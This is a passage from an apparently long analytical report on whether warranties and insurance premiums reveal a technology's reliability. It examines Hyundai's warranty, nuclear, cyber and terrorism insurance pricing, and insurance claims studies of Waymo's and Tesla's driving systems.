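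Independent ratings did not support that confidence at the time. J.D. Power counts the problems that owners report in their first 90 days with a new car. Quality Magazine's *Korean Vehicles Improve Initial Quality* (2004) reports that Korean brands had 272 problems per 100 vehicles in 1998 and 117 in 2004, by which time they had overtaken American and European brands for the first time. The magazine attributes this 57% fall mainly to Hyundai. Fortune (2015) reports that Korean brands led that year's J.D. Power study by the widest margin ever. J.D. Power (2018) ranked Genesis, Kia and Hyundai, all part of the same group, as the top three brands.

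The promise therefore came before most of the recorded improvement. Hyundai's immediate aim seems to have been to counter a bad reputation. Another article in Fortune says that recalls, complaints and poor ratings forced Hyundai to offer the warranty. Choi and Ishii calculated that, for some buyers, the two extra years of powertrain warranty Hyundai already offered in 1998 did not make up for Honda's better reputation.

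Later accounts sometimes confuse the order of events. In an article by Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, MacDuffie says that Hyundai began a major push for quality in 2001 and announced the warranty at the same time, but it had announced the warranty more than two years earlier. WardsAuto's *Hyundai Extends Warranty to 2010* (2006) quotes an executive as saying that ten-year cover was "only possible" because of the company's high quality standards. That may have been true in 2006, when Hyundai extended the offer, but it does not explain the decision to introduce the warranty in 1998.

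The warranty was also less costly to Hyundai than it sounds. Elgin Hyundai's *10-Year / 100,000-Mile Powertrain Protection*, a dealer's summary of the terms, says that full coverage on 1999 to 2003 models applied only to the original owner and immediate family, and excluded taxis, rental cars and delivery vehicles. Someone who drove 15,000 miles a year would reach the mileage limit in under seven years. Hyundai also started gaining customers immediately, but would not have to pay for the additional powertrain repairs until after five years or 60,000 miles, when the old warranty would have ended.

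Choi notes that Hyundai's US market share rose from 1.1% to 4% in the years after the announcement. The warranty probably helped, but lower prices, better designs and the improvement in quality may have helped too. By 2006, the company had sold 2.75 million cars under the warranty, which would have given it a strong financial reason to prevent breakdowns, so the warranty could have contributed to the improvement in quality. *Fortune* considers a change of leadership equally important, and the ratings alone don't show how much each contributed.

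Hyundai's cars in 1998 were less reliable than its warranty suggested. The warranty did signal that the company intended to improve, although 90-day ratings cannot show whether an engine will last ten years. Other carmakers' warranties do not all follow this pattern. Quality Magazine reports that Isuzu offered ten years of drivetrain cover after its J.D. Power score had improved by 39% over five years. Volkswagen, whose powertrain warranty matched Hyundai's in 1998, cut it to five years in 2002.

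### Whether the promise itself improves reliability

Aircraft engines provide a better test of whether having to pay for failures makes a manufacturer reduce them. Rolls-Royce offers airlines two kinds of maintenance contract. Under the traditional kind, the airline pays for parts and labour whenever an engine needs work, so Rolls-Royce earns money from breakdowns. Under a performance-based contract, the airline pays for each hour the engine flies, and Rolls-Royce pays for repairs.

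Guajardo Andrades compared the two using five years of company records on 763 engines, 305 of which had at least one unplanned removal for repair. Engines under performance-based contracts flew 25% to 40% longer between unplanned removals. Rolls-Royce seems to have achieved this by scheduling maintenance more often and working more carefully.

The effect was statistically significant only after a correction for how airlines chose their contracts. An airline that expects engine trouble has more reason to choose the contract under which Rolls-Royce pays for repairs, so a simple comparison would hide some of the contract's benefit. The correction depends on a statistical model of that choice, so the estimate is less certain than one from an experiment that assigned contracts at random. But the estimate stayed in roughly the same range when Guajardo Andrades measured reliability in other ways.

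For cars, Chu and Chintagunta found no significant link between past warranties and later quality. One possible reason is that a car warranty gives the manufacturer a weaker incentive than a performance-based contract does. Under such a contract, Rolls-Royce earns money for each hour an engine flies and does the maintenance itself. A carmaker pays only for covered repairs, and the owner decides how to drive the car and whether to change the oil.

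### Conditions that made warranties informative

A warranty is better evidence when both sides can easily tell that the product has failed. Kirmani and Rao give the example of a light bulb guaranteed for 1,000 hours. Hardly anyone counts how long a bulb has been on, so its maker risks little by promising too much. It is much easier to prove that an engine has seized. For an AI system, a guarantee that a website will stay online is also easy to check, but a guarantee of "accurate answers" may be as hard to check as the light bulb's.

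The seller must also be able to pay warranty claims, and customers must be able to enforce them. Even in an established industry, a company can promise more than it can afford. In 2012, warranty costs put the truck maker Navistar at risk of bankruptcy, according to CFO, a magazine for finance executives. Repeat sales give a seller another reason to keep its word, but Kirmani and Rao argue that a warranty can work without them if courts will enforce it. This is why warranties suit products that people buy only once in several years. Where enforcement is weak, customers have to rely more on the seller's reputation.

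Finally, sellers must be free to choose their warranty terms, and those terms must differ between competitors. Lázár notes that the major makers of computer servers offered similar warranties and did not change them as their products improved. Nobody could have used the terms to rank the makers or to detect the improvement.

Retailers can also discourage a reliable manufacturer from offering a longer warranty. *Crossed signals*, a study of appliance and electronics sales at a large retailer, found that independent shops are likely to promote brands with shorter warranties because they can then sell the customer an extended service contract. A reliable manufacturer may therefore keep its warranty short to keep the shops' support, and in that case the short warranty is not evidence that its products break down more often.

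## How insurers priced earlier new technologies

An insurer asked to cover a new technology may have almost no record of failures to work from, whereas a carmaker that writes a warranty has usually tested its engines for years. For some earlier technologies, enough records survive to compare what insurers charged or refused to cover with the losses that followed. The main question is whether prices changed before the losses or only afterwards.

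### Nuclear power

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, but a major accident could have cost far more than any insurer would cover. Insurers could offer a total of $60 million in liability cover, according to a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission report on the Price-Anderson Act. That law, passed in 1957, added $500 million of government cover and capped the industry's liability at the combined $560 million. From 1975, Congress gradually replaced the government's share with payments that reactor owners would make after an accident.

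The $60 million limit shows how much money insurers would risk on a technology with no claims history, but not how likely they thought an accident was. Their prices are better evidence of how they judged that likelihood.

Wood (1981), in *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island*, examined the prices that insurers charged in 1973. Herbert Denenberg, a former insurance commissioner of Pennsylvania, had presented them that year at a licensing hearing for the Three Mile Island plant. A typical reactor owner paid $32,500 for the first $1 million of cover. The price then fell in steps, to $1,625 per million for cover between $20 million and $40 million, and to $1,000 per million from there to the limit of $95 million. Denenberg assumed that expenses took 42% of the premium, which left 58% for claims. For the layer between $20 million and $40 million, this gives:

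*$1,625 × 0.58 / $1,000,000 = 0.00094, or about 1 in 1,060 per reactor-year*

A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down, and insurers settled the damage claims for $25 million, which falls within that layer. American reactors had by then run for about 500 reactor-years, so the accident happened about twice as early as the price implied. The government's 1975 *Reactor Safety Study* was much further off. According to Wood, its figures implied one accident this costly every 33,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the chance of one within 500 reactor-years would have been 1.5%, compared with 38% at the insurers' rate.

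Insurers underestimated the danger of nuclear power, but by much less than the government did. They set their prices two years before the government's study and six years before the accident. Wood pointed out that Price-Anderson rested on the belief that insurers exaggerated the danger.

However, one accident is not enough to show that the insurers were accurate. With one accident in 500 reactor-years, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about one per 90 reactor-years to one per 20,000. That range excludes the government's figure but includes many guesses much worse than the insurers'.

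The calculation also assumes that insurers made no unusual profit and wanted no extra payment for taking risk. Wood doubted the second assumption. The manager of the insurance pools had said that no company would tie up its money for less than $1,000 per million dollars of cover. The price of the top layers was therefore a minimum that insurers would have charged even if they thought a large accident almost impossible. Part of the $1,625 may also have been a charge for tying up capital.

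The cost of the accident also kept rising. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives a final cost of about $71 million, including legal costs, after the last lawsuit ended in 2003. A loss of that size reaches the layers priced at $1,000 per million, for which the same method gives a chance of 1 in 1,700. By that measure the insurers were wrong by a factor of more than three, although a dollar paid in 2003 was worth much less than one in 1973.

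### Checking the claim of accurate pricing

Trout (2025), who is also the lead author of *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, makes a stronger claim for nuclear insurers in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* The paper says that their premiums implied a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years, compared with once in 20,000 in the government's study, and that later data proved the insurers more accurate. Readers could easily take this to mean that insurers were already pricing nuclear risk accurately in the 1970s.

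The figure of 1 in 400 comes from Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981), in *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*, a study for the NRC. They worked backwards from premiums, much as Denenberg had. For liability insurance, the average premium was $380,000 per reactor, of which they assumed 70% was available for claims. They attributed 99% of claims costs to major accidents. If a major accident cost insurers anything from $25 million to the policy limit of $160 million, with every amount equally likely, the average would be $92.5 million:

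*$380,000 × 0.70 × 0.99 / $92.5 million = 0.0028, or about 1 in 350 per reactor-year*

Chernick and colleagues then adjusted for refunds and investment income and made a similar calculation for property insurance. They settled on about 1 in 400, with extremes of around 1 in 200 and 1 in 750. They added no separate risk load, partly because even a total loss would have cost the insurers they examined only about 4% of a year's profits.

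The result depends heavily on the assumed cost of an accident. The same premium would imply a rate of about 1 in 600 if every major accident cost $160 million, but about 1 in 95 if every one cost $25 million.

The bigger problem is that these premiums were for 1981, and insurers set them after Three Mile Island. Chernick and colleagues also counted one accident in 416 reactor-years at large American reactors, or one in 517 if they included small ones. An insurer could have arrived at roughly 1 in 400 by dividing one accident by the years of operation. The 1981 prices were consistent with what had already happened, so they are not evidence that insurers could foresee the risk. The 1973 prices, set before the accident, are the better test, and they were too low.

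Trout also calls the estimate a "core damage frequency", but Chernick and colleagues estimated how often an accident would cost insurers a large sum or force a plant to close early. The gap between 1 in 400 and 1 in 20,000 is a factor of 50, not the "two orders of magnitude" Trout describes.

For confirmation, Trout cites Taylor (1992), *Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident*, in which NRC staff estimated how close each recorded mishap had come to damaging a reactor core. They concluded that the risk had fallen substantially since the 1970s. They trusted this trend but wrote that the absolute level of risk had "large uncertainties". Checking a figure of 1 in 400 requires the absolute level, so the report provides little support for the insurers' accuracy.

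There is better evidence that nuclear insurers can tell safer plants from more dangerous ones. The insurance pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, inspects each site and can add a surcharge to the site's premium. Trout reports that the pool's ratings correlate with the NRC's reports and with a safety index that the industry usually keeps private. The full premium is a poorer guide to a plant's reliability. According to Chernick and colleagues, premiums varied mainly with reactor size and nearby population and property, which affect the cost of an accident more than its probability.

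The average price of nuclear cover has changed little since 1973. That year, $95 million of cover cost $250,000, or about $2,600 per million, based on the sum of the layers in Wood's figures. By 1981 the average was about $2,400 per million. In 2025, according to the NRC, the owner of a site with one reactor paid about $1.1 million for $500 million of cover, or $2,200 per million. The comparison is rough because the limits differ and the pool refunds part of its premiums. Still, the average price shows no sign of the Three Mile Island accident and little sign of the improvement in safety that followed.

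Insurers did not withdraw after the accident either. American Nuclear Insurers reports that it raised its maximum policy limit from $140 million to $160 million soon afterward.

### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance pays for losses from hacking, data theft and computer failures. The market is much larger than the nuclear insurance market and produces claims every year, so it provides a better record of how prices respond to losses.

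| Year | US loss ratio | Claims and premiums |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 32.4% | Two large attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya; premiums stay stable until 2019 |
| 2018 | 42% or lower | Claims become more frequent |
| 2019 | About 45% | Claims become more frequent again |
| 2020 | 67% | Average claim rises 66% |
| 2021 | 66–67% | Average claim rises 25%; premiums rise sharply |
| 2022 | 45% | Average claim rises 7%; total premiums rise 50% |
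| 2023 | 42% | Total premiums hardly change |

The 2017 ratio comes from Trout, who gives 40% to 60% as the usual target range. The later ratios come from analyses by the insurance broker Aon, reported in *US Cyber Insurers Saw Improved Performance in 2021 as Loss Ratio Drops* (2022), by Ayers (2023), in *US Cyber Loss Ratios Returned to 2019 Levels in 2022*, and in The Insurer's *US market premium drops in 2023 on declining written premium per policy*. Risk & Insurance's *U.S. Cyber Insurance Market Slows, Adapts in 2023* gives almost the same figures for the peak and for 2023, from the rating agency AM Best. The changes in claims are for policies that cover only cyber risks and come from *US Cyber Insurers' Performance Improved in 2022 Amid Favorable Trends*.

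Premiums lagged behind claims. Claims became more frequent in 2018 and 2019 while premiums stayed stable. The loss ratio jumped in 2020, but insurers didn't raise premiums sharply until 2021 and 2022. A forecaster who waited for higher premiums would have learned about the problem two or three years after claims began to increase.

Cyber insurers' results seem to have improved in 2022 mainly because insurers collected more money, not because cyberattacks had become less costly overall. If total premiums rise by 50% and the total cost of claims stays the same, a loss ratio of 67% falls to 45%, which is almost exactly what happened that year. The comparison is approximate because loss ratios use the premiums insurers have earned rather than the premiums on policies they have just sold.

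Security may also have improved. Claims on cyber-only policies became 12% less frequent in 2022, and some insurers had begun to require multi-factor authentication, in which users give a second proof of identity in addition to a password.

Trout argues that insurers had priced cyberattacks well and that the losses of 2020 and 2021 were a side effect of the COVID-19 pandemic, which almost nobody foresaw. Employees began working from home, often on poorly protected systems, and criminals took advantage. The claims data only partly fit this account. Claims had been getting more frequent for two years before the pandemic, but in 2020 they became less frequent and their average size rose. Ransomware could explain the larger claims, because criminals who lock a company's files can demand much more money from each victim.

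The insurers' mistake was not ruinous. Even in 2020, they paid out only about two-thirds of what they earned in premiums. Insurance Journal (2024) reports that payouts on cyber-only policies averaged 48% of earned premiums over nine years, which the rating agency Fitch called "highly profitable". Cyber premiums were high enough over the whole period, but they gave poor early warning of losses.

### Cyber losses on older policies

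Loss ratios for cyber insurance also leave out losses from attacks that are covered by other kinds of policy. Trout takes the low ratio in 2017 as evidence that insurers had successfully priced in the NotPetya malware. But NotPetya caused about $3 billion in insured losses worldwide, and the US cyber insurance market was too small to have covered losses that large.

Ayers's figures imply that American cyber premiums were about $4.8 billion in 2021, after several years of growth. Even if the market had been that large in 2017, a loss ratio of 32.4% would mean total claims of less than $1.6 billion. At least $1.4 billion of NotPetya's insured cost must therefore have fallen on insurers in other countries or on policies not sold as cyber insurance.

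The drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion under its property insurance for losses from the NotPetya cyberattack. Its insurers argued that the attack was an act of war, which the policies excluded. American courts sided with Merck, which settled with the insurers in January 2024, more than six years after the attack.

Many older policies covered cyberattacks silently, neither naming nor excluding them, so nobody could have learned from Merck's property premium how likely such an attack was. Nobody could have predicted these losses from cyber insurance premiums and loss ratios either, because the losses fell on other policies.

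### Terrorism after 11 September 2001

Terrorism coverage provides the clearest record of insurers suddenly withdrawing, though terrorism is not a technology. Before September 2001, American insurers usually covered terrorism within ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. Trout notes that they had reacted little to earlier attacks that caused hundreds of millions of dollars in losses.

The attacks of 11 September cost insurers $32.5 billion, making them the most expensive event insurers had faced at the time. Insurers and reinsurers quickly excluded terrorism or charged far more to cover it. O'Hare Airport in Chicago paid over 275 times as much as before for each dollar of cover.

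The price could rise this much without insurers thinking an attack on O'Hare had become 275 times more likely, because they had previously charged almost nothing and any serious price would have been a huge increase. The attacks had also used up much of their capital, and reinsurers were no longer willing to share the risk. Insurers now knew that one attack could cause enormous losses, but had little idea how often to expect one. In Hogarth and Kunreuther's survey, actuaries charged most when the probability was vague and the losses would all occur together, and both conditions applied here.

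The same causes could explain other withdrawals, including the AI exclusions that some insurers are now adding. An exclusion that follows a large loss may depend more on how much capital insurers have than on the probability of another loss.

Insurers have since tried to model terrorism, though Trout reports that underwriters have little confidence in the results. The US government's terrorism insurance programme also asks insurers to estimate what hypothetical attacks would cost. In one, described in AI Frontiers, a bomb in a shipping container destroys much of a port. These estimates can show which losses would occur together, but not how likely an attack is.

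Trout concludes that insurers price risks they recognise well but fail badly with risks they have never considered. Trout gives COVID-19 as an example. Life insurers had models of epidemics and coped fairly well. Insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not foreseen long lockdowns, and many wrongly believed that their policies excluded pandemics.

This distinction is easier to make afterwards than beforehand. Insurers knew about terrorism before 2001 and had already paid claims for attacks, but they had not considered an attack on that scale. A forecaster can more easily check whether a policy names a risk and whether the insurer charges for it. Before September 2001, insurers did not charge for terrorism cover.

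### When insurers make a technology safer

Insurers may also help to prevent failures, and a fall in losses is then partly their own doing.

Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to manage the new hazards of electricity, as Trout and colleagues recount. A laboratory can overload a cable to see whether it catches fire, which provides evidence long before enough buildings burn down to show a pattern in claims. Some insurers hope that standards for AI agents will play a similar role. A certificate shows that a product met a standard, but not how often the product fails. The laboratory's founding also doesn't show whether fire premiums rose before or after losses.

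The Closed Claims Project collected malpractice insurers' files on closed anaesthesia claims so that anaesthetists could look for recurring mistakes. Trout and colleagues write that the resulting guidance helped to sharply reduce deaths and made insurance easier to get. A commonly reported estimate is that deaths from anaesthesia fell from about 1 in 10,000 operations to 1 in 100,000.

Insurers deserve some credit for the tenfold fall, but probably not most of it. They supplied the files, while anaesthetists analysed them and changed how they worked. Hospitals also began using better equipment to monitor patients' oxygen and breathing during the same period. Nobody compared hospitals that had the project's findings with similar ones that didn't, so there is no reliable way to calculate the insurers' share.

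The claims files alone could not have measured the fall either. They contain patients who were harmed and made a claim, but not the number of operations that went well. They also arrive late, because a malpractice case can take years to close. They were more useful for finding out why patients died than for estimating how often.

Insurers have had more direct influence in nuclear power. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, describes how the insurance pool's engineers inspect plants and send the owners recommendations. A second insurer, owned jointly by the power companies, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that does its own inspections. In one case, a company had ignored warnings, and the institute took them to the company's board and to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The company's chief executive lost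 his job.

Plants did become safer. Taylor's report says that by 1990 the average reactor had about 1.6 unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, close to the industry's goal of 1.5. Changes after Three Mile Island also made a backup cooling system 5 to 100 times more reliable. The NRC's staff credited much of this to regulation, but said they could not measure how much was due to the NRC, the institute or the power companies. Insurers' share is even harder to estimate because much of their influence came through the institute.

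### Which prices led and which lagged

Rocket launches could be a better test than most of these cases. They are frequent, and a failure is usually obvious within minutes. The insurer and the owner also agree on the satellite's value beforehand, so a premium converts easily into a break-even failure rate. But launch policies often cover the satellite's first months in orbit too, so the premium reflects the risk of satellite faults as well as rocket failures. A fair test would compare launch-only premiums for each rocket with its later failures.

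| Case | Timing | Relation between price and losses |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, 1973 premiums | Six years before Three Mile Island | Lead, but the implied accident rate was too low and there was only one accident |
| Nuclear power, 1981 premiums | Two years after Three Mile Island | Lag; the estimate matches the record insurers already had |
| Cyber insurance | Claims more frequent from 2018; premiums up sharply from 2021 | Lag of two to three years |
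| Cyberattacks under older policies | Insurers had set no price for the risk | No relation |
| Terrorism | Almost no charge before September 2001; withdrawal afterwards | Lag |
| Electricity | Insurers began testing products in 1894 | Unknown for premiums; tests could find faults before claims did |
| Anaesthesia | Doctors studied claims after cases closed | Unknown for premiums; claims data lagged but helped to prevent deaths |
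| Space launch | Needs premiums and failures for each rocket | Unknown |

The only case in the table where the price came before the losses rests on a single accident. The cases are also not a random sample. Nuclear and terrorism insurance are well documented because disasters led researchers and governments to study them, and people remember Underwriters Laboratories and the Closed Claims Project because they succeeded. Insurers have probably priced many other technologies well, or lost money on them, without anyone studying the results. Several of the comparisons also come from Trout, who works for a company that insures AI. The cases show that an insurer's price can come before the losses, but they don't show how often this happens.

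## Insurance claims and premiums for self-driving cars

Insurance evidence is easier to interpret for self-driving cars than for nuclear plants, because crashes are common, miles are easy to count, and insurers know how often human drivers cause claims. The evidence comes from two kinds of system. Waymo runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat, within areas it chooses. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) can steer, brake and change lanes, but the driver must supervise it and take over when it makes a mistake. Researchers have studied claims against Waymo, while the evidence for Tesla is mostly insurance discounts.

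### Two studies of claims against Waymo

In 2022, Waymo began a research partnership with Swiss Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers. Waymo (2022) explained that actuaries usually work from past losses, and that self-driving cars had too few collisions for this to work. The partners compared liability claims, which people make against a driver or company they blame for a crash. Property damage claims are for things such as another person's car, and bodily injury claims are for harm to people.

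The first study covered 3.8 million miles that Waymo's cars drove in San Francisco and Phoenix without a human at the wheel. Swiss Re estimated how many claims human drivers would have faced in the same zip codes, using records of over 600,000 claims and 125 billion miles. According to Waymo (2023), human drivers had 3.26 property damage claims and 1.11 bodily injury claims per million miles, compared with 0.78 and zero for Waymo. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo's cars therefore had about three property damage claims and no injury claims, while human drivers would have had about 12 and four.

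The second study, which Waymo (2024) announced that December, added Los Angeles and Austin and covered 25.3 million miles. The human baseline came from over 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles. Waymo had nine property damage claims, 88% fewer than the 78 human drivers would have had. It had two bodily injury claims, 92% fewer than the 26 human drivers would have had.

Waymo's cars are newer than most, which might have explained part of the difference, so the second study also compared them with recent models that have driver-assistance features. Against those cars, the reductions were still 86% and 90%, according to the summary in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

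### How much nine claims can establish

With so few claims, luck could have affected the result. The Poisson distribution, which describes how often independent events occur when their average rate is steady, gives a way to measure the uncertainty. If Waymo's true average over 25.3 million miles were 17.1 property damage claims, it would have a 2.5% chance of nine or fewer. If the true average were 4.1, it would have a 2.5% chance of nine or more. The 95% interval therefore runs from 4.1 to 17.1 claims, and comparing each end with the 78 expected claims gives the range for the reduction:

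*1 − 17.1/78 = 78%, and 1 − 4.1/78 = 95%*

For the two injury claims, the interval runs from 0.24 to 7.2. Against 26 expected claims, the reduction is between 72% and 99%.

The first study was much less conclusive. It found no injury claims, but the same calculation gives a reduction of between 13% and 100%. For property damage, the range is 29% to 95%. A reader of the 2023 announcement could reasonably have concluded that Waymo caused fewer claims than human drivers, but not that it had eliminated injuries.

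These intervals treat the human baseline as exact. Its random error is tiny because it includes so many claims, but it could still be systematically wrong. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) points out that the first study relied on estimates of how far insured people drove each year, which may be inaccurate. If people drove further than Swiss Re thought, their true rate of claims per mile was lower. But the error would have to be very large to change the second study's conclusion, because even at the end of the interval least favourable to Waymo, human drivers would have had 4.6 times as many property damage claims.

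### Open claims, different roads and disputed fault

Both injury claims in the second study were still open when it came out, so either could have closed without payment. Claims that nobody had made yet are a bigger concern, because injured people may take months or years to file. Waymo drove only about 10 million driverless miles before 2024, so roughly 15 million of the study's 25.3 million miles came from 2024, the year Waymo announced the results. If five more injury claims eventually arrived, the reduction would fall from 92% to 73%, with an interval of 45% to 89%.

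Human drivers are harder to match with Waymo's cars by road type than by zip code. A person who insures a car in central San Francisco may do much of their driving on freeways outside the city. Waymo did not run driverless cars on freeways in those years, with or without passengers. Freeways generally have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so including them probably made the human drivers look safer and the comparison less favorable to Waymo. Other differences, such as the time of day and how busy the streets are, could favor either side.

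A liability claim is only a rough guide to fault, and Waymo calls such claims "a proxy for at-fault collisions". Insurers sometimes settle because it is cheaper than disputing a claim. A driver who scratches a neighbour's bumper may pay in cash, while the owner of a car scratched by a robotaxi is more likely to make a formal claim, which would make Waymo look worse than human drivers. But Waymo's cars record their surroundings, which may deter false claims against the company. The number of claims also doesn't show how much they cost.

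Waymo helped write the studies and supplied its own claims and mileage data. One stated aim of its partnership with Swiss Re was to help self-driving cars reach the roads faster, which could give Swiss Re a new market. This makes an independent check more valuable, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

### Independent crash counts and newer figures

The best such check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American car insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) used crash reports that self-driving car companies had to file with the federal government between July 2021 and December 2024. Many of the incidents were trivial, such as a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot. Human drivers would never report these to the police, so the researchers read each crash description and judged whether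 a reasonable person would have reported it. Of 736 crashes across all companies, 159 met or might have met that standard. Of those 159, 64 involved Waymo cars driving without a human driver.

Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles in that period, so its rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles. This was 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower. These comparisons exclude freeways for both groups.

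The 68% is smaller than Swiss Re's 88% partly because it includes crashes that other people caused. The researchers judged that Waymo was, or might have been, the main cause of only 10 of the 64 crashes, or 0.2 per million miles. An average police-reported crash involves about 1.8 vehicles. If one driver is mainly to blame for each crash, human drivers cause about 56% of the crashes they are in, or 2.3 per million miles. By this rough calculation, Waymo causes 91% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, close to Swiss Re's figure for property damage claims. The two methods are not fully independent, because Waymo supplied the crash descriptions and the mileage for both.

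In the IIHS data, other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than human-driven cars, although with 13 such crashes the difference could be due to chance. The data don't support the possible criticism that robotaxis avoid blame by braking so abruptly that other drivers hit them from behind.

Waymo's advantage varied between cities. Its crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin the rates were about the same, based on just two Waymo crashes. San Francisco is the more important exception because Waymo had 25 crashes there, enough to give an interval of about 4% to 58% for the reduction.

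Waymo's own comparison gives a far better result for San Francisco, with 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Most of the gap comes from the human crash rate used as a benchmark. Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles there, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. Waymo adds an estimate of crashes that people don't report to the police, and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Both adjustments are reasonable, and together they account for much of the fivefold difference. Even in a deliberately harsh test, which compares Waymo's own, broader count of injury crashes in San Francisco (0.67 per million miles) with the lower human rate, Waymo's rate is 47% lower.

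Waymo's figures now cover far more driving than either claims study. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, more than ten times the 25.3 million miles in the second Swiss Re study. In September 2026, Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. The second figure is based on about three crashes, compared with the 58 that human drivers would have had.

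| Source | Driverless miles | Measure | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Swiss Re study | 3.8 million | Property damage claims | 76% (29–95%) |
| First Swiss Re study | 3.8 million | Bodily injury claims | 100% (13–100%) |
| Second Swiss Re study | 25.3 million | Property damage claims | 88% (78–95%) |
| Second Swiss Re study | 25.3 million | Bodily injury claims | 92% (72–99%) |
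| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Crashes a person would report | 68% (60–75%) |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Injury crashes | 81% (68–89%) |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Injury crashes | 82% (79–85%) |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Serious injury or death | 95% (85–99%) |

The intervals for the Swiss Re studies and for Waymo's latest figures are again calculated as if the human rate were exact, so they don't reflect the disagreement over which human drivers to compare against. Empty cars also lower the injury figures. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS study's 64 crashes had nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt. This benefits the public, but it isn't evidence of better driving.

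Waymo's advantage has been stable, with an 82% reduction in injury crashes reported at 170 million miles and again at 220 million (Waymo, 2026). Both figures are cumulative, so a recent change would take time to show. Waymo is also moving into new conditions. Its five main areas get little snow, but in July 2026 it was preparing to carry passengers in Denver, where snow is common.

None of this evidence extends to other companies. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that studies of crash rates can cover only the operators that publish their mileage. General Motors' robotaxi company, Cruise, had 41 driverless crashes in the IIHS data that a person might have reported to the police, but without mileage that number can't be converted into a comparable rate. Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into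 its path. A company with a good record has a reason to publish its mileage, so not publishing it may be weak evidence of a worse record, as in Grossman's example of the box of apples. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) calls for better federal data so that researchers can monitor these fleets as they grow.

In 2017, before the claims studies, Teoh and Kidd estimated that Google's self-driving cars had a crash rate 64% lower than that of human drivers. The insurance data added evidence about who was to blame for crashes.

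### Why premiums might follow slowly

Waymo doesn't publish what it pays for insurance, so the claims can't be compared with its premiums. But standard actuarial methods give some idea of how far premiums might lag behind claims data like this.

An insurer with limited data on a new group usually blends the group's own record with the rate for a larger, more familiar one. Actuaries call the weight on the group's own record its credibility. Under one common rule, a record gets full weight once it contains 1,082 claims. With fewer, the weight is the square root of the number of claims divided by 1,082:

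*weight = √(9 / 1,082) = 9%*

If an insurer gave 9% weight to Waymo's nine property damage claims and 91% to the human rate, it would lower its loss estimate by only 8%. The Poisson calculation, using the same nine claims, ruled out any reduction smaller than 78%. The credibility rule is meant to stop insurers overreacting to a lucky year, but it works badly when a group has few claims because it is safe. A forecaster who saw an 8% discount could easily mistake the insurer's caution for a judgement that the cars were only slightly safer.

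Insurers can use better methods, such as the one in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, which applies credibility weights to self-driving cars that move into new operating conditions and uses Waymo's public mileage to measure exposure. Even then, the total premium might not fall as fast as the number of crashes. Self-driving cars carry expensive sensors in exposed places, where a minor bump can break them. Cover for damage to the car itself could therefore become more expensive while liability cover becomes cheaper.

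### Root's Autopilot discount

Some insurers have acted sooner on driver-assistance systems. In March 2017, Root, an Ohio start-up, introduced a discount for Teslas with Autopilot, an earlier system that could steer and control speed under the driver's supervision. Fortune (2017) reports that Root created the discount after a federal investigation found that Tesla's crash rate had fallen by almost 40% once Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, became available.

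In 2019, a consultancy called Quality Control Systems cast doubt on that finding. It obtained the government's data and found that mileage records were incomplete for most of the cars. Among cars with complete records, crashes had become more frequent after Autosteer was installed.

Insurance claims offer a separate check. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), IIHS's sister organisation, collects claims from insurers that cover 85% of private cars in the United States. In 2018, IIHS summarised an HLDI analysis of Tesla's Model S. The car's crash-avoidance features together brought benefits, but adding Autopilot reduced only collision claims, which pay for damage to the insured driver's own car. The analysis therefore somewhat supported a Root discount on collision cover, but not on liability.

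Forecasters also learned little new from Root's discount, because Root based it on a public government figure. Any errors in that figure would have carried over into the discount. Root risked its own money on the estimate, but that didn't make the estimate more accurate.

### Partial automation in claims data

Studies of other carmakers' systems show how easy it is to credit a driving system for a reduction in claims that comes from the car's other safety features. IIHS (2024) describes HLDI's results for Nissan and BMW models with partial automation, which keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead. Nissan Rogues with automatic emergency braking and a collision warning had 8% fewer property damage liability claims. Nissan's partial automation system, ProPILOT Assist, brought no further benefit. BMWs with similar braking and warning features had 13% fewer such claims,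 and those that also had adaptive cruise control had 25% fewer. BMW's partial automation also brought no statistically significant further reduction.

HLDI could easily have missed a benefit, because its claims data don't show whether the system was in use or what type of road the car was on. Suppose drivers switch a system on for 10% of their miles and it prevents half of the crashes on those miles. If those miles are as risky as average, total claims fall by only 5%. They fall by less if people use the system mostly on freeways, where claims are rarer.

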